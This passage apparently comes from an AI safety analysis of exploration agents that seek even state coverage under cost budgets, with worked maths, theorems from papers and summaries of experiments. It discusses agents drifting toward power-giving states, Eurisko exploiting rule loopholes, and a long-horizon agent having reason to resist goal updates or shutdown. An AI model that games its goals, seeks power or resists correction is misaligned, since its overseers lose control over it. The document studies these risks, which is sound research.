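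The penalty therefore makes the problem of unlisted hazards only slightly worse, but the agent was visiting them from the beginning. In the drug story, the programmers learn about one drug at a time because the AI only looks for a new one when they ban the last. A coverage seeker would have tried every drug it could get in the first round. Its designers would find the gaps in their list much sooner, but only because the agent had already done everything missing from it. Spending half a percent of its time on unlisted hazards may be acceptable if the harm is a scuffed wall, but not if it is a fire, which a single visit is enough to cause.

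Gains in ability also cause problems for coverage, even without a ban. An agent that discovers what the hook in cell 4 is for can then reach ten more states. If the designer wrote the cost function before anyone knew about those states, it assigns no cost to any hazards among them.

### Would anyone build such an agent?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital's article. He agreed with most of the argument but doubted that people would build systems that maximize something and use an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He saw the problem as one of many reasons not to give an AI an explicit, directly defined goal, and he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. The article's author suspected that their underlying disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over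 a rich space of options. Christiano had hopes for "approval agents", which choose the actions a human overseer would approve of. The author bet that these would also turn out to be maximizers once somebody worked out the details.

Constrained coverage has the form Christiano described. Researchers have already built agents with this objective, but only in small simulations, and his prediction matters mainly for advanced systems.

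Christiano's criticism may apply less strongly here for two reasons. First, coverage is usually a stage of training, not the agent's final goal. Second, his broader point was that if you want something that can't be explicitly defined, you shouldn't build a system that maximizes something explicitly defined. Designers who want even coverage can define it exactly but can't define the exceptions, so his objection applies to the handwritten cost function. A designer could try to learn the exceptions instead of writing them by hand.

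### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has proposed this kind of learning. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat these patches as examples and infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place or light. He hopes that a system with enough varied patches could infer very different rules that nobody had given it, such as not imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether this can work without the system learning to manipulate people instead.

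The vases are an easy case because the intended rule is simpler than a list of colors, and learning methods tend to find simple rules. But the simplest rule isn't always the intended one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button, and a system that learns this may try to get the button pressed by any means. Arbital's article gives a more general reason for pessimism about learning from examples. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and the same is true of "bad". The article argues that labeled examples are unlikely to cover every way an option can be bad, so the problem will return when the agent gets new options.

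For a coverage seeker, learned patches could fill gaps in the designer's list of hazards. An agent given examples of hot plates, vases and pillars might learn to avoid anything hot or fragile, including the vase that Safety Gym's designers left without a cost. But these examples all involve physical damage, so they give the agent no reason to treat picking up a key differently from picking up a pebble. It wouldn't learn to avoid gaining access unless somebody included examples of that.

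### A war game that kept changing its rules

In one real case, people repeatedly patched the rules against a computer program. In 1981 Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet for the national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a budget of a trillion credits and over a hundred pages of rules to follow. Lenat describes one of the winning tricks in *Nature of Heuristics II*. Players had to keep some ships away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this, and when a ship at the front was moderately damaged, it traded places with one of them. The directors responded by making such swaps slower from 1982 on. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. For example, a damaged ship could sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility.

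The ship that sank itself fits the argument fairly well, since it was another way of getting damaged ships out of the line, but the fleet as a whole fits less well. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a 1981 fleet made up mostly of slow, heavily armored ships and a 1982 fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armor. The first fleet also included a tiny defensive ship that almost nothing could hit. That ship became nearly useless when the directors prohibited repairs, and in the second fleet a ship with practically no defense played a key role. Eurisko designed this later ship using a general rule from the previous year, to choose designs that are nearly extreme.

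Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the directors announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko won again, and the directors told Lenat they would discontinue the tournaments if it entered and won in 1983.

Eurisko kept finding loopholes, but the next one wasn't always close to the last, so designers can't rely on finding it just by looking at strategies similar to the one they banned. The case is weaker evidence about what a program does by itself, because Lenat checked the results about every twelve hours of running time, removed rules he considered bad, and gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win. Eurisko was also searching for fleets that win, whereas a coverage seeker in the same game would have tried the losing fleets as well.

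### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result about incomplete goals. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. Each attribute i has a value sᵢ with a minimum of bᵢ, and the person's utility U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Under this trade-off assumption, once C(s) reaches 0, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot optimizes a proxy, which is a goal that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

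Theorem 1 concerns a robot whose optimization settles at some final state s\*. For every attribute k that the proxy ignores,

sₖ\* = bₖ

Every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy's value, so the robot wouldn't have settled there.

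An attribute's minimum may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when optimization becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, this happens if moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and the limit on an ignored attribute is low enough. Their second theorem shows that the first condition is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The table adds numbers to this example, assuming that no value can fall below zero and that the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

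| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| On the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility first improves and then falls below where it started.

### Updating the goal over time

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in the person's utility, provided that the included attributes contribute to both in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is hard in practice, because there are probably many omitted attributes and nobody knows what they all are.

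Another remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. The result is better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an ignored attribute only as far as it needs to for its gains. The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

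sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and assigns them the same value as the person does, any change that improves the proxy also improves utility, as long as the new state is close to the current one. The person can repeat this step, updating the proxy each time.

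In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers are right to reward the first two. When all four values reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designers should stop using this proxy. Their mistake was to keep using it after that point.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If U is concave, C is convex, and the person lets the robot change only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in each round, the process converges to the best possible state. For updating to work, the robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not stop them from changing its goal.

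### Where the theorem fails for coverage

Suppose people care how often the key is on its hook, and the agent's objective ignores this. A coverage seeker without costs leaves the key there 37.5 percent of the time, whereas it would never do so if Theorem 1 applied. The trade-off assumption fails because taking more of an ignored resource doesn't always improve coverage. Once the agent's visits are evenly spread, holding the key for longer would only reduce their entropy.

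The assumption can still hold when the resource is scarce. For example, people and the agent might share a building's 100 units of electricity per episode, with the agent needing one unit for each room it visits.

| Rooms in the building | Units used without costs | Units used if five rooms are forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 |

In the small building, the agent leaves most of the electricity for other people, and forbidding five rooms saves a little more. In the large building, it uses all of it, as the theorem predicts. Forbidding five rooms there saves none because 115 others remain, more than the agent has the electricity to visit.

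The model also assumes that more of each counted attribute is always better, but a coverage seeker tries to visit every level of a recorded resource equally often. The theorem comes closer to the truth in the version of the coin town where the description omits coins but three coins open the gate, because the agent then has no reason to put any back.

A hazard budget works much like the limit bₖ, except that the designer chooses it and it isn't part of the model. The agent gains nothing by being safer than the budget requires, so in the grid it uses all of a budget of 4. Resources without a cost have no such limit, and only the environment and the agent's need for them determine how much the agent takes.

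The result about updating the goal is encouraging for designers who add costs during training, since a coverage seeker soon shows them which hazards they missed. But one of the result's conditions may fail, because a new cost can close off states the agent would otherwise cover. A capable agent that planned for the long run could therefore have a reason to prevent the update, just as it could for early shutdown.

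### Counting everything at the wrong rates

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer can't avoid the theorem just by adding costs for keys, money and everything else that matters. The paper responds to an objection by the philosopher Sven Neth, who argued that the original model considers only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy could count every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

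In their version, the proxy rises with every attribute that people care about, but it may trade them off at different rates than people would. The Pareto frontier consists of the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible values are bounded, some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to drive human value to η or below exactly when the frontier contains a state with value η or less. For example, a restaurant's AI might count both meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs them, it could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

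The theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that estimating that likelihood would require an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce. Counting every attribute at least ensures that the agent ends up on the frontier, so it won't give up some of one attribute without gaining in another.

Another of their examples shows how differently a single mistake affects a maximizer and a coverage seeker. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People assign values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three safe outcomes and 0 to the crash. An AI that agrees with them about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause a crash if it optimizes well. More generally, in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, one wrong value can be enough to cause the worst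 outcome. A coverage seeker that could reset the trains and try again would cause a crash a quarter of the time if its designer had forgotten to put a cost on it. With 1,000 possible outcomes, it would do so 0.1 percent of the time, which is still too often for a railroad.

The problem of wrong rates also arises for costs, because the designer has to choose a budget for each one. In a 160-step episode, an agent that spreads its time evenly over the grid's sixteen states holds the key for 100 steps. If the designer put a cost on holding the key but allowed 110 steps of it, the constraint would have no effect on the agent's power, even though the list of costs was complete.

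## How does penalizing a hazard change the time spent gaining power?

In the grid, forbidding the hot plate slightly increases the share of time that an agent rewarded for coverage holds the key. A cost budget of zero leaves fourteen of the sixteen states, and the agent has the key in nine of them. Because it spreads its time evenly across the available states, it holds the key 64.3 percent of the time instead of 62.5. Its time in cell 4, beside the hook, rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. State entropy doesn't determine how often the agent takes the key down and puts it back, since many policies produce the same even spread.

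Holding the key for longer doesn't give the agent more options on average. Before the ban, an average of 6.25 states lay within two steps of the agent. After the ban, the average is 6.14 if the hot plate still counts as reachable and 5 if it doesn't. The hot plate has seven states within two steps, which is more than average, so the agent loses a little power by staying off it.

The effect also depends on where the hazard is. If the hot plate were in cell 9, inside the locked room, the agent could stand on it only while holding the key. Forbidding that cell would then leave fifteen states, nine of them with the key, and the agent's time with the key would fall to 60 percent.

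These shifts are small, but other environments produce large ones in both directions. The numerical examples below are original calculations that apply published theorems about entropy to environments small enough to solve by hand.

### The permitted distribution nearest to an even spread

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log₂ (p(s)/q(s))

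It is zero when the two are the same and grows as p puts more time where q puts little. It isn't an ordinary distance, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ. If u is the even spread over n states, the formula simplifies to

D(p‖u) = log₂ n − H(p)

as Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, points out. The first term is a constant, so the distribution with the highest entropy is also the one nearest to an even spread. In the grid, an agent that leaves the key on its hook is at least 1.42 bits away from an even spread, while an agent that only avoids the hot plate can get within 0.19 bits.

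Constrained coverage therefore amounts to finding the nearest point in the set of distributions that the agent can attain within its budget. If this set is convex, it has exactly one nearest point, so every optimal agent spends the same amount of time in power-giving states.

### The smallest change from the old behavior

A constraint might be expected to make an agent reorganize everything it does. For one kind of coverage seeker, the opposite is true, and this follows from a theorem in geometry. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied how to find the nearest distribution in a convex set and showed that the divergence behaves in many ways like a squared distance. Suppose that linear equations define the set, apart from the rule that no share can be negative. Let q be the member of the set nearest to u. Then every other member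 p satisfies an analogue of Pythagoras's theorem:

D(p‖u) = D(p‖q) + D(q‖u)

The last term is the same for every p, so ranking the members by their divergence from u gives the same order as ranking them by their divergence from q. If a designer later forbids part of the set, the permitted member nearest to the even spread u is also the one nearest to q, the agent's previous behavior.

Occupancy measures meet the condition if they count pairs of state and action. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out the equations:

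Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in state s. On the right, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the final sum runs over the pairs (s′, a′) that can lead there. Every equation is linear in the shares, so the attainable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A coverage seeker that maximizes state-action entropy, like the one Wolf and colleagues study, therefore makes the smallest change in its behavior, as measured by the divergence, that satisfies the budget.

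Yang and Spaan's agent maximizes only the entropy of states, and the result can fail for such an agent. For example, suppose an agent moves between a corridor and two rooms, A and B. In the corridor, it can wait or enter a room, and from a room it always returns to the corridor on the next step. The designer then forbids room A. The table shows the long-run shares of time in the corridor, room A and room B.

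| What the agent spreads evenly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time over states | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| Time over state-action pairs | 60 / 20 / 20 | 67 / 0 / 33 |

The second agent has five pairs to cover: waiting, entering A, leaving A, entering B and leaving B. Before the ban, it spends a fifth of its time on each. Afterwards, it spends a third on each of the remaining three. If room B held a cabinet of keys, the ban would increase this agent's time with them by two thirds and double the first agent's.

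The first agent could have made a smaller change. The split it chooses is 0.5 bits from its old behavior, while a split of 67, 0 and 33 percent is 0.42 bits away. The theorem doesn't apply because one of the layout's limits on this agent's state shares is an inequality (at least half the time in the corridor) rather than an equation. For general convex sets, Csiszar proves only that D(p‖u) is at least as large as the sum on the right, which isn't enough to keep the two rankings the same. When the agent can spread its time perfectly evenly, as in the grid, q and u are the same distribution, so the rankings match.

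What counts as "smallest" also depends on the divergence used. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a Pythagorean theorem for a different divergence, which compares how two policies act in each state and weights the states by how often the first policy visits them. The theorem covers restrictions that apply to each state separately, such as a ban on certain actions, but not a budget shared by all states.

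### Where the displaced time goes

When a constraint reduces the time an agent spends in hazards, the agent has to spend that time elsewhere. It is easiest to calculate where that time goes if the agent can distribute its time across states in any way, for example because it can jump from any state to any other.

An extra moment in state s adds roughly −ln d(s) to the entropy (with natural logarithms) and uses c(s) units of the budget. Let λ be the entropy that the agent could gain from one more unit of budget. The net value of a moment in s is then −ln d(s) − λc(s). At the optimum, this value is the same for every state the agent uses, because otherwise the agent could improve its spread by moving time from a state with a lower value to one with a higher value. It follows that

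d(s) ∝ exp(−λc(s))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is called exponential tilting. Csiszar proved that the nearest distribution has this form for any finite number of linear constraints with fixed values, and *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) also treats constraints that set only an upper limit, as a budget does. If the agent's old behavior already meets the budget, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the agent uses the whole budget, and λ takes whatever value makes the total cost equal to it. In Yang and Spaan's algorithm, λ appears as a "safety weight" that the program raises when recent episodes went over the budget and lowers when they stayed under it.

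Suppose there are ten states: four hazards with a cost of 1, three ordinary states and three power-giving states. The budget in the table is the largest share of time the agent may spend on hazards.

| Budget | λ | Hazards | Ordinary states | Power-giving states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 0.44 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 1.79 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
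| 1% | 4.19 | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 50% | 50% |

At a budget of 10 percent, λ is ln 6. The agent spends 2.5 percent of its time in each hazard and 15 percent in each of the other states, six times as much. The constraint has raised the agent's time in power-giving states by half, although the designer wrote nothing about power.

The increase follows a simple formula. If hazards took up a share h of the time before the constraint and take up b afterwards, the time left for everything else grows from 1 − h to 1 − b. The agent divides it in the same proportions as before, so the share of every unpenalized state is multiplied by

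(1 − b)/(1 − h)

In the example, this displacement multiplier is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, at a budget of 10 percent and 1/0.6, or about 1.67, at a budget of zero. It is 2 for the warehouse agent, which took the guard's badge twice as often once the alarmed gate was forbidden (h = 1/2, b = 0).

The multiplier is the same for ordinary states as for power-giving ones. The agent therefore splits its unpenalized time between the two groups in the same proportion before and after the constraint, and doesn't shift towards power. The multiplier is close to 1 unless hazards took up much of the agent's time. If they took up 2 percent, even a complete ban can't raise any unpenalized state's share by more than about 2 percent of its old value. To double the time spent in power-giving states, a ban has to cover states where the agent spent half its time.

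When costs differ in size, the agent can spend more time in a penalized state than it did before the costs were added. Suppose that four of the ten states have a cost of 1, one has a cost of 0.1 and five have none, and that the average cost per step may not exceed 0.1. The agent's time in the state with the small cost rises from 10 to 12.9 percent. A state gains time whenever exp(−λc(s)) is above its average over all states, which can happen for a hazard with a small cost when the other hazards have much larger costs.

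A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty instead of setting a budget chooses λ directly, and b then depends on the environment. With λ at ln 6, the agent spends 10 percent of its time on hazards if four of ten states are hazards, but 40 percent if forty of fifty are. No finite penalty reduces this time to zero in this model, because the reward per unit of time in a state grows without limit as the time spent there approaches zero.

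### Actions that lead to a hazard

Most agents can't jump between states, so the value of an action also depends on where it leads. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derive the corresponding formula for agents that maximize their long-run average reward while staying close to a reference behavior. If the reward is minus the cost and the reference is the agent's old behavior, the formula becomes

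new share of (s, a) ∝ old share of (s, a) × exp(λA(s, a))

A(s, a) = −c(s, a) + (expected V of the next state) − V(s)

Each state has a number V, which is lower where costs are harder to avoid later. So even if an action has no cost of its own, the agent can spend less time on it because it leads to a hazard, or more time because it leads away from one.

In the corridor example, suppose that each step in room A has a cost of 1, and that an agent maximizing state-action entropy is limited to spending 10 percent of its time there instead of its usual 20. Entering room A has no cost, but its share of the agent's time also falls from 20 to 10 percent, because each entry leads to a step inside. The shares for waiting, entering room B and leaving room B each rise from 20 to 26.7 percent.

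The displacement multiplier still gives the right answer if h and b include both the hazard and the approach to it. Together these took up 40 percent of the time before the penalty and 20 percent afterwards, so the multiplier is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. Counting only the room would give 0.9/0.8, or 1.13, which is too low. Counting only the states on a designer's list therefore underestimates the displacement when the agent has no other use for the routes that lead to them.

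### A lock that takes half an episode to open

An agent with plenty to do elsewhere may not pursue power that takes a long time to acquire. Forbidding some of those other activities can lead the agent to pursue it.

Imagine an agent whose home has m states that it may visit freely, and a lock that takes half an episode to open. Behind the lock is a room with ten more states. The example rests on three assumptions:

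- Waiting at the lock is a single state, however far the lock has turned.
- The description of a state doesn't record whether the agent holds a key or has opened the lock.
- Moving around inside the home or inside the room takes no extra time.

Let x be the share of all time that the agent spends at the lock. In an episode where it opens the lock, it spends the other half in the new room, so the room's share is also x, divided among ten states. The agent could leave the room early, but it gains nothing by doing so, because it visits each state in the room less often than each state at home. The home gets the remaining 1 − 2x, and the entropy is

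H = −x ln x − x ln(x/10) − (1 − 2x) ln((1 − 2x)/m)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = 1/(2 + m/√10)

The agent opens the lock in a fraction 2x of its episodes. The table assumes that the home has twenty states and that the designer forbids some of them.

| Home states still allowed | Episodes in which the agent opens the lock | Time in the new room |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 12% |
| 10 | 39% | 19% |
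| 5 | 56% | 28% |
| 1 | 86% | 43% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

Forbidding fifteen of the twenty home states more than doubles how often the agent opens the lock, because it leaves the agent fewer states to visit at home. The time needed to open the lock and the size of the room stay the same.

The formula for the two turnstiles gives the same result. An episode at the lock and in the room has an entropy of 2.66 bits, the same as an even spread over 6.3 states, so the agent opens the lock in 6.3/(6.3 + m) of its episodes. The displacement multiplier also matches, because the fifteen forbidden states took up 57 percent of the agent's time before the ban, leaving 43 percent for the others, and 1/0.43 is 2.3.

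Different assumptions change the figures but not their direction. In a 160-step episode, for instance, the lock might have eighty one-step stages, and the state description might record each one.

| Version | Opens the lock, all 20 home states allowed | Opens the lock, 5 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 24% | 56% |
| Opening takes 90% of the episode | 8% | 26% |
| The description records that the lock is open | 35% | 61% |
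| The description records eighty stages of opening | 74% | 92% |

If the state description records that the lock is open, the agent can return home after opening it and count the same places again as new states. If the description records the stages of opening the lock, the agent covers new states while it works, so it hardly needs the room as a reason to open it.

The relative increase is largest for the slow lock. Before any costs were added, the agent would open the lock in about one episode in twelve, and a designer watching it might reasonably conclude that it had little tendency to seek what was behind the lock. After the ban, it would open the lock in one episode in four.

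### Power behind a hazard

A hazard can also lie between the agent and the power-giving states. In the grid, if there were a wall between cells 1 and 4, the agent could reach the hook only by crossing the hot plate. Fetching the key and carrying it out would then take at least two steps on the plate, one each way.

The table gives the share of time that the agent holds the key in 160-step episodes, ignoring small losses from the fixed starting position.

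| Budget (steps on the hot plate) | Original grid | Grid with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 0 | 64.3% | 0 |

With a budget of zero, the walled agent can reach only cells 1, 2, 3 and 6, and it never touches the key. With a budget of 2 or more, the wall doesn't affect how long the agent spends with the key, because the agent incurs the cost only once per episode and can then use the key for the rest of the episode.

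As the budget tightens step by step in the walled grid, the agent's time with the key rises gradually and then drops to zero. Results at small positive budgets are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a complete ban.

*Guardian* (2025), a method for safe exploration, enforces something close to a complete ban instead of adding a cost. An external rule marks each action in each state as permitted or not, and the policy may choose only permitted actions. If the rule forbade stepping onto the hot plate, the agent would hold the key slightly more often in the original grid and never in the walled one, as in the bottom row of the table.

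The penalty also changes which part of the episode the agent spends holding the key. In the original grid, the agent can return the key to the hook and fetch it again without penalty. With the wall and a budget of 2, a second trip would exceed the budget, so the agent spends roughly the first third of each episode without the key, then fetches it once and keeps it until the end. Anyone else who needed the key would find it gone for one long stretch instead of several short ones.

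A hazard that the agent has to cross only once matters less as episodes get longer. Two steps on the hot plate take up 1.25 percent of a 160-step episode and 0.125 percent of a 1,600-step episode, but they give the agent the same access in both. A fixed limit on the number of these steps therefore restricts power no more in a long episode than in a short one. If the designer limits the share of time instead, longer episodes make access easier. A limit of 0.1 percent allows 0.16 steps in the short episode, which is too few for a trip every time, and 1.6 steps in the long one.

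Even a budget below 2 doesn't keep the agent from reaching the hook, because the usual limit applies to the average over episodes, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. A budget of 0.2 still allows one full trip in every ten episodes. A limit of one step in each episode, however, would stop the agent from ever carrying the key out.

### Renaming states that have costs

According to the renaming argument, if one branch contains a renamed copy of another, a coverage seeker without costs does at least as well on the first branch as on the second. This is also true when states have costs, provided one additional condition holds.

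Let φ be a renaming that turns every occupancy measure on the small branch into one that the agent can attain on the large branch. The additional condition is that no state becomes more costly when it is renamed:

c(φ(s)) ≤ c(s) for every state s on the small branch

If an occupancy measure d on the small branch meets the budget, its copy φ·d on the large branch does too, because each share of time costs the same or less. The copy also has the same entropy, so the highest entropy achievable within the budget is at least as high on the large branch as on the small one. If costs depend on actions, the same argument works for state-action pairs.

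The hot plate satisfies the condition in the two-turnstile version of the grid because standing on it costs the same with or without the key. With a budget of zero, nine states remain behind the turnstile that gives the agent the key and five behind the other, so the agent takes the key in 9/14, or 64.3 percent, of its runs.

The condition fails if the designer adds a cost for carrying the key through the hall, perhaps because a guard objects. Renaming any state in the hall as the same state with the key then raises its cost. With a budget of zero, the agent can't use the key turnstile, because it would incur a cost on its first step.

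But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Suppose the only cost is for standing in cell 6 with the key. Renaming "cell 6 without the key" as "cell 6 with the key" then breaks the condition. Yet banning that state would still leave nine states behind the key turnstile and six behind the other, so the large branch is still better.

The argument also only compares two branches under the same costs, not the agent's behavior before and after the designer adds them. If the only hazard is cell 9 in the locked room, renaming the hall without the key as the hall with the key adds no cost, so the argument holds and the agent still favors the key. But banning that cell reduces the share of runs in which the agent takes the key from 62.5 to 60 percent.

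### Which side loses more coverage

To find the direction of the change, compare how much coverage the costs remove on each side. Let N₁ be the number of states that the agent can effectively cover by gaining power, and N₂ the number it can cover without doing so. The effective number is 2 raised to the highest attainable entropy, which is simply the number of states if the agent can visit all of them equally often. As with the turnstiles, an agent without costs gives the first side a share of

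N₁/(N₁ + N₂)

Suppose that a ban reduces these numbers to N₁′ and N₂′. The share given to power rises if

N₁′/N₁ > N₂′/N₂

The time spent gaining power falls if the ban removes a larger fraction of the power-giving states than of the other states, and it stays the same if the fractions are equal. N₁′, the number of power-giving states left after the ban, counts only those the agent can reach without breaking the ban. If the only route to them is forbidden, N₁′ is zero, even if the states beyond it are harmless.

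| Environment | Coverage left with power | Coverage left without it | Share given to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states, four hazards | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 30% → 50% |
| Grid, hot plate in the hall | 9 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 62.5% → 64.3% |
| Grid, hot plate in the locked room | 9 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 62.5% → 60% |
| Home with a slow lock | 6.3 of 6.3 | 5 of 20 | 24% → 56% |
| Grid, hot plate before the hook | 0 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 62.5% → 0 |

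For a positive budget, each state that the agent can freely visit counts as exp(−λc(s)) of a state instead of one or none. At a budget of 10 percent in the ten-state example, each hazard counts as one sixth of a state. The side without power then counts as 3.67 states instead of 7, and the side with power still counts as 3, so the share of the side with power is 3/6.67, or 45 percent.

If hazards were distributed at random with respect to power, a ban would remove about the same fraction on both sides and leave the agent's interest in power roughly unchanged. Real cost functions aren't random. People lock up dangerous things, such as chemicals and high-voltage equipment, so penalizing them removes more coverage behind the lock than in front of it. On the other hand, designers mostly write costs for places they know. If nobody has considered what an agent could do with a password, none of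 the states it opens up has a cost, and N₁′ equals N₁. Every hazard the designer then penalizes elsewhere raises the share of time the agent spends using the password, provided that the budget is tight enough to have any effect and the route to the password stays open.

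## What have experiments with constrained explorers measured?

Researchers have trained agents to seek coverage under cost constraints in several simulated environments. With the better methods, the agents learned to cover the permitted states while staying close to their cost budgets. The experiments measured coverage, cost and, in some cases, success at a later task. They didn't measure how much time agents spent in states that gave them power, and most of the environments had no such states.

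### A safety weight that follows the budget

CEM, the algorithm that Yang and Spaan introduced, was the first practical method for constrained coverage. In each round of training, the agent runs 20 episodes with its current policy. The program then adjusts the safety weight, which determines how much costs count against coverage:

new weight = max(0, old weight + learning rate × (average cost − budget))

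In *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang (2023) reports a budget of 10 and a learning rate of 0.001 for BasicNav, an open floor with a hazard in the middle. If the episodes in one round cost 310 on average, the weight on cost rises by 0.3. It can fall by at most 0.01 per round, because costs can't drop below zero, so undoing that rise takes at least thirty rounds. Training lasts 200 rounds, so a bad start could leave the agent more cautious than its budget requires for much of that time.

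After setting the weight, the program changes the policy in small steps that raise state entropy and lower cost. It stops when the new occupancy measure differs too much from the old one, and the next round begins.

In a continuous environment the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the program can't count visits. Instead, it measures the distance from each sampled state to its k-th nearest neighbor among the samples, with k set to 50 in BasicNav and 4 elsewhere. Larger distances mean the visits are more spread out. The estimate therefore depends on the units in the state description. If picking up a key changed the description by only 0.01, states with and without the key would look like close neighbors, and the agent would have little reason to pick it up for its own sake.

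Yang and Spaan compared CEM with three other methods, using ten random seeds for each. MEPOL, by Mutti and colleagues, maximizes state entropy and ignores costs. The other two are versions of SAC-λ, which makes the agent's actions as random as possible while keeping to a budget. One adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Environment | Budget | Steps per episode | Share of steps allowed in hazards | Did the SAC-λ agents improve their coverage much? |
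|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 10 | 1,200 | 0.8% | No |
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 400 | 0.1% | Yes |
| CartPole | 5 | 300 | 1.7% | Yes |
| PointGoal | 25 | 500 | 5% | No |
| CarButton | 25 | 500 | 5% | No |

MEPOL explored well everywhere but exceeded the budgets. Both SAC-λ agents learned to stay within them, but they left parts of the safe area unvisited even where their coverage improved. Only CEM combined broad coverage with safety in all five environments.

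### Where the visits went

MEPOL and CEM estimate entropy in the same way, and Yang gave them the same settings except those for safety, so comparing them is close to comparing the same coverage-seeking agent with and without a cost constraint. Yang and Spaan published heat maps of the final policies in BasicNav, MountainCar and CartPole. They show MEPOL visiting both dangerous and safe areas, while CEM spreads its visits over the safe areas.

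This is direct evidence of displacement, since CEM's agent had to spend the time it no longer spent in hazards in other states. But Yang and Spaan describe the maps in words and give no visit shares, so the maps don't show whether every safe state gained in the same proportion, as the theory predicts for an agent that can move freely. The CartPole map also shows only the cart's position and the pole's angle, not their speeds.

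In PointGoal, the predicted effect is small. In the configuration that Yang prints, the program places eight circular hazards with a radius of 0.2 in a square with sides of 3, so they cover at most 11 percent of it. If the robot spread its time evenly over the square and then had to keep within a 5 percent limit, its time in each safe spot would rise by about 7 percent (0.95/0.89). Even if the square had contained a key, this increase would be hard to see on a heat map.

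The vase in this configuration has no cost, as in one of Safety Gym's own goal tasks, although Yang describes it as something the robot should avoid. Counting vase collisions with and without the hazard costs would have been a small test of whether those costs push the robot towards harms that the designer left out, but the published results include only total costs.

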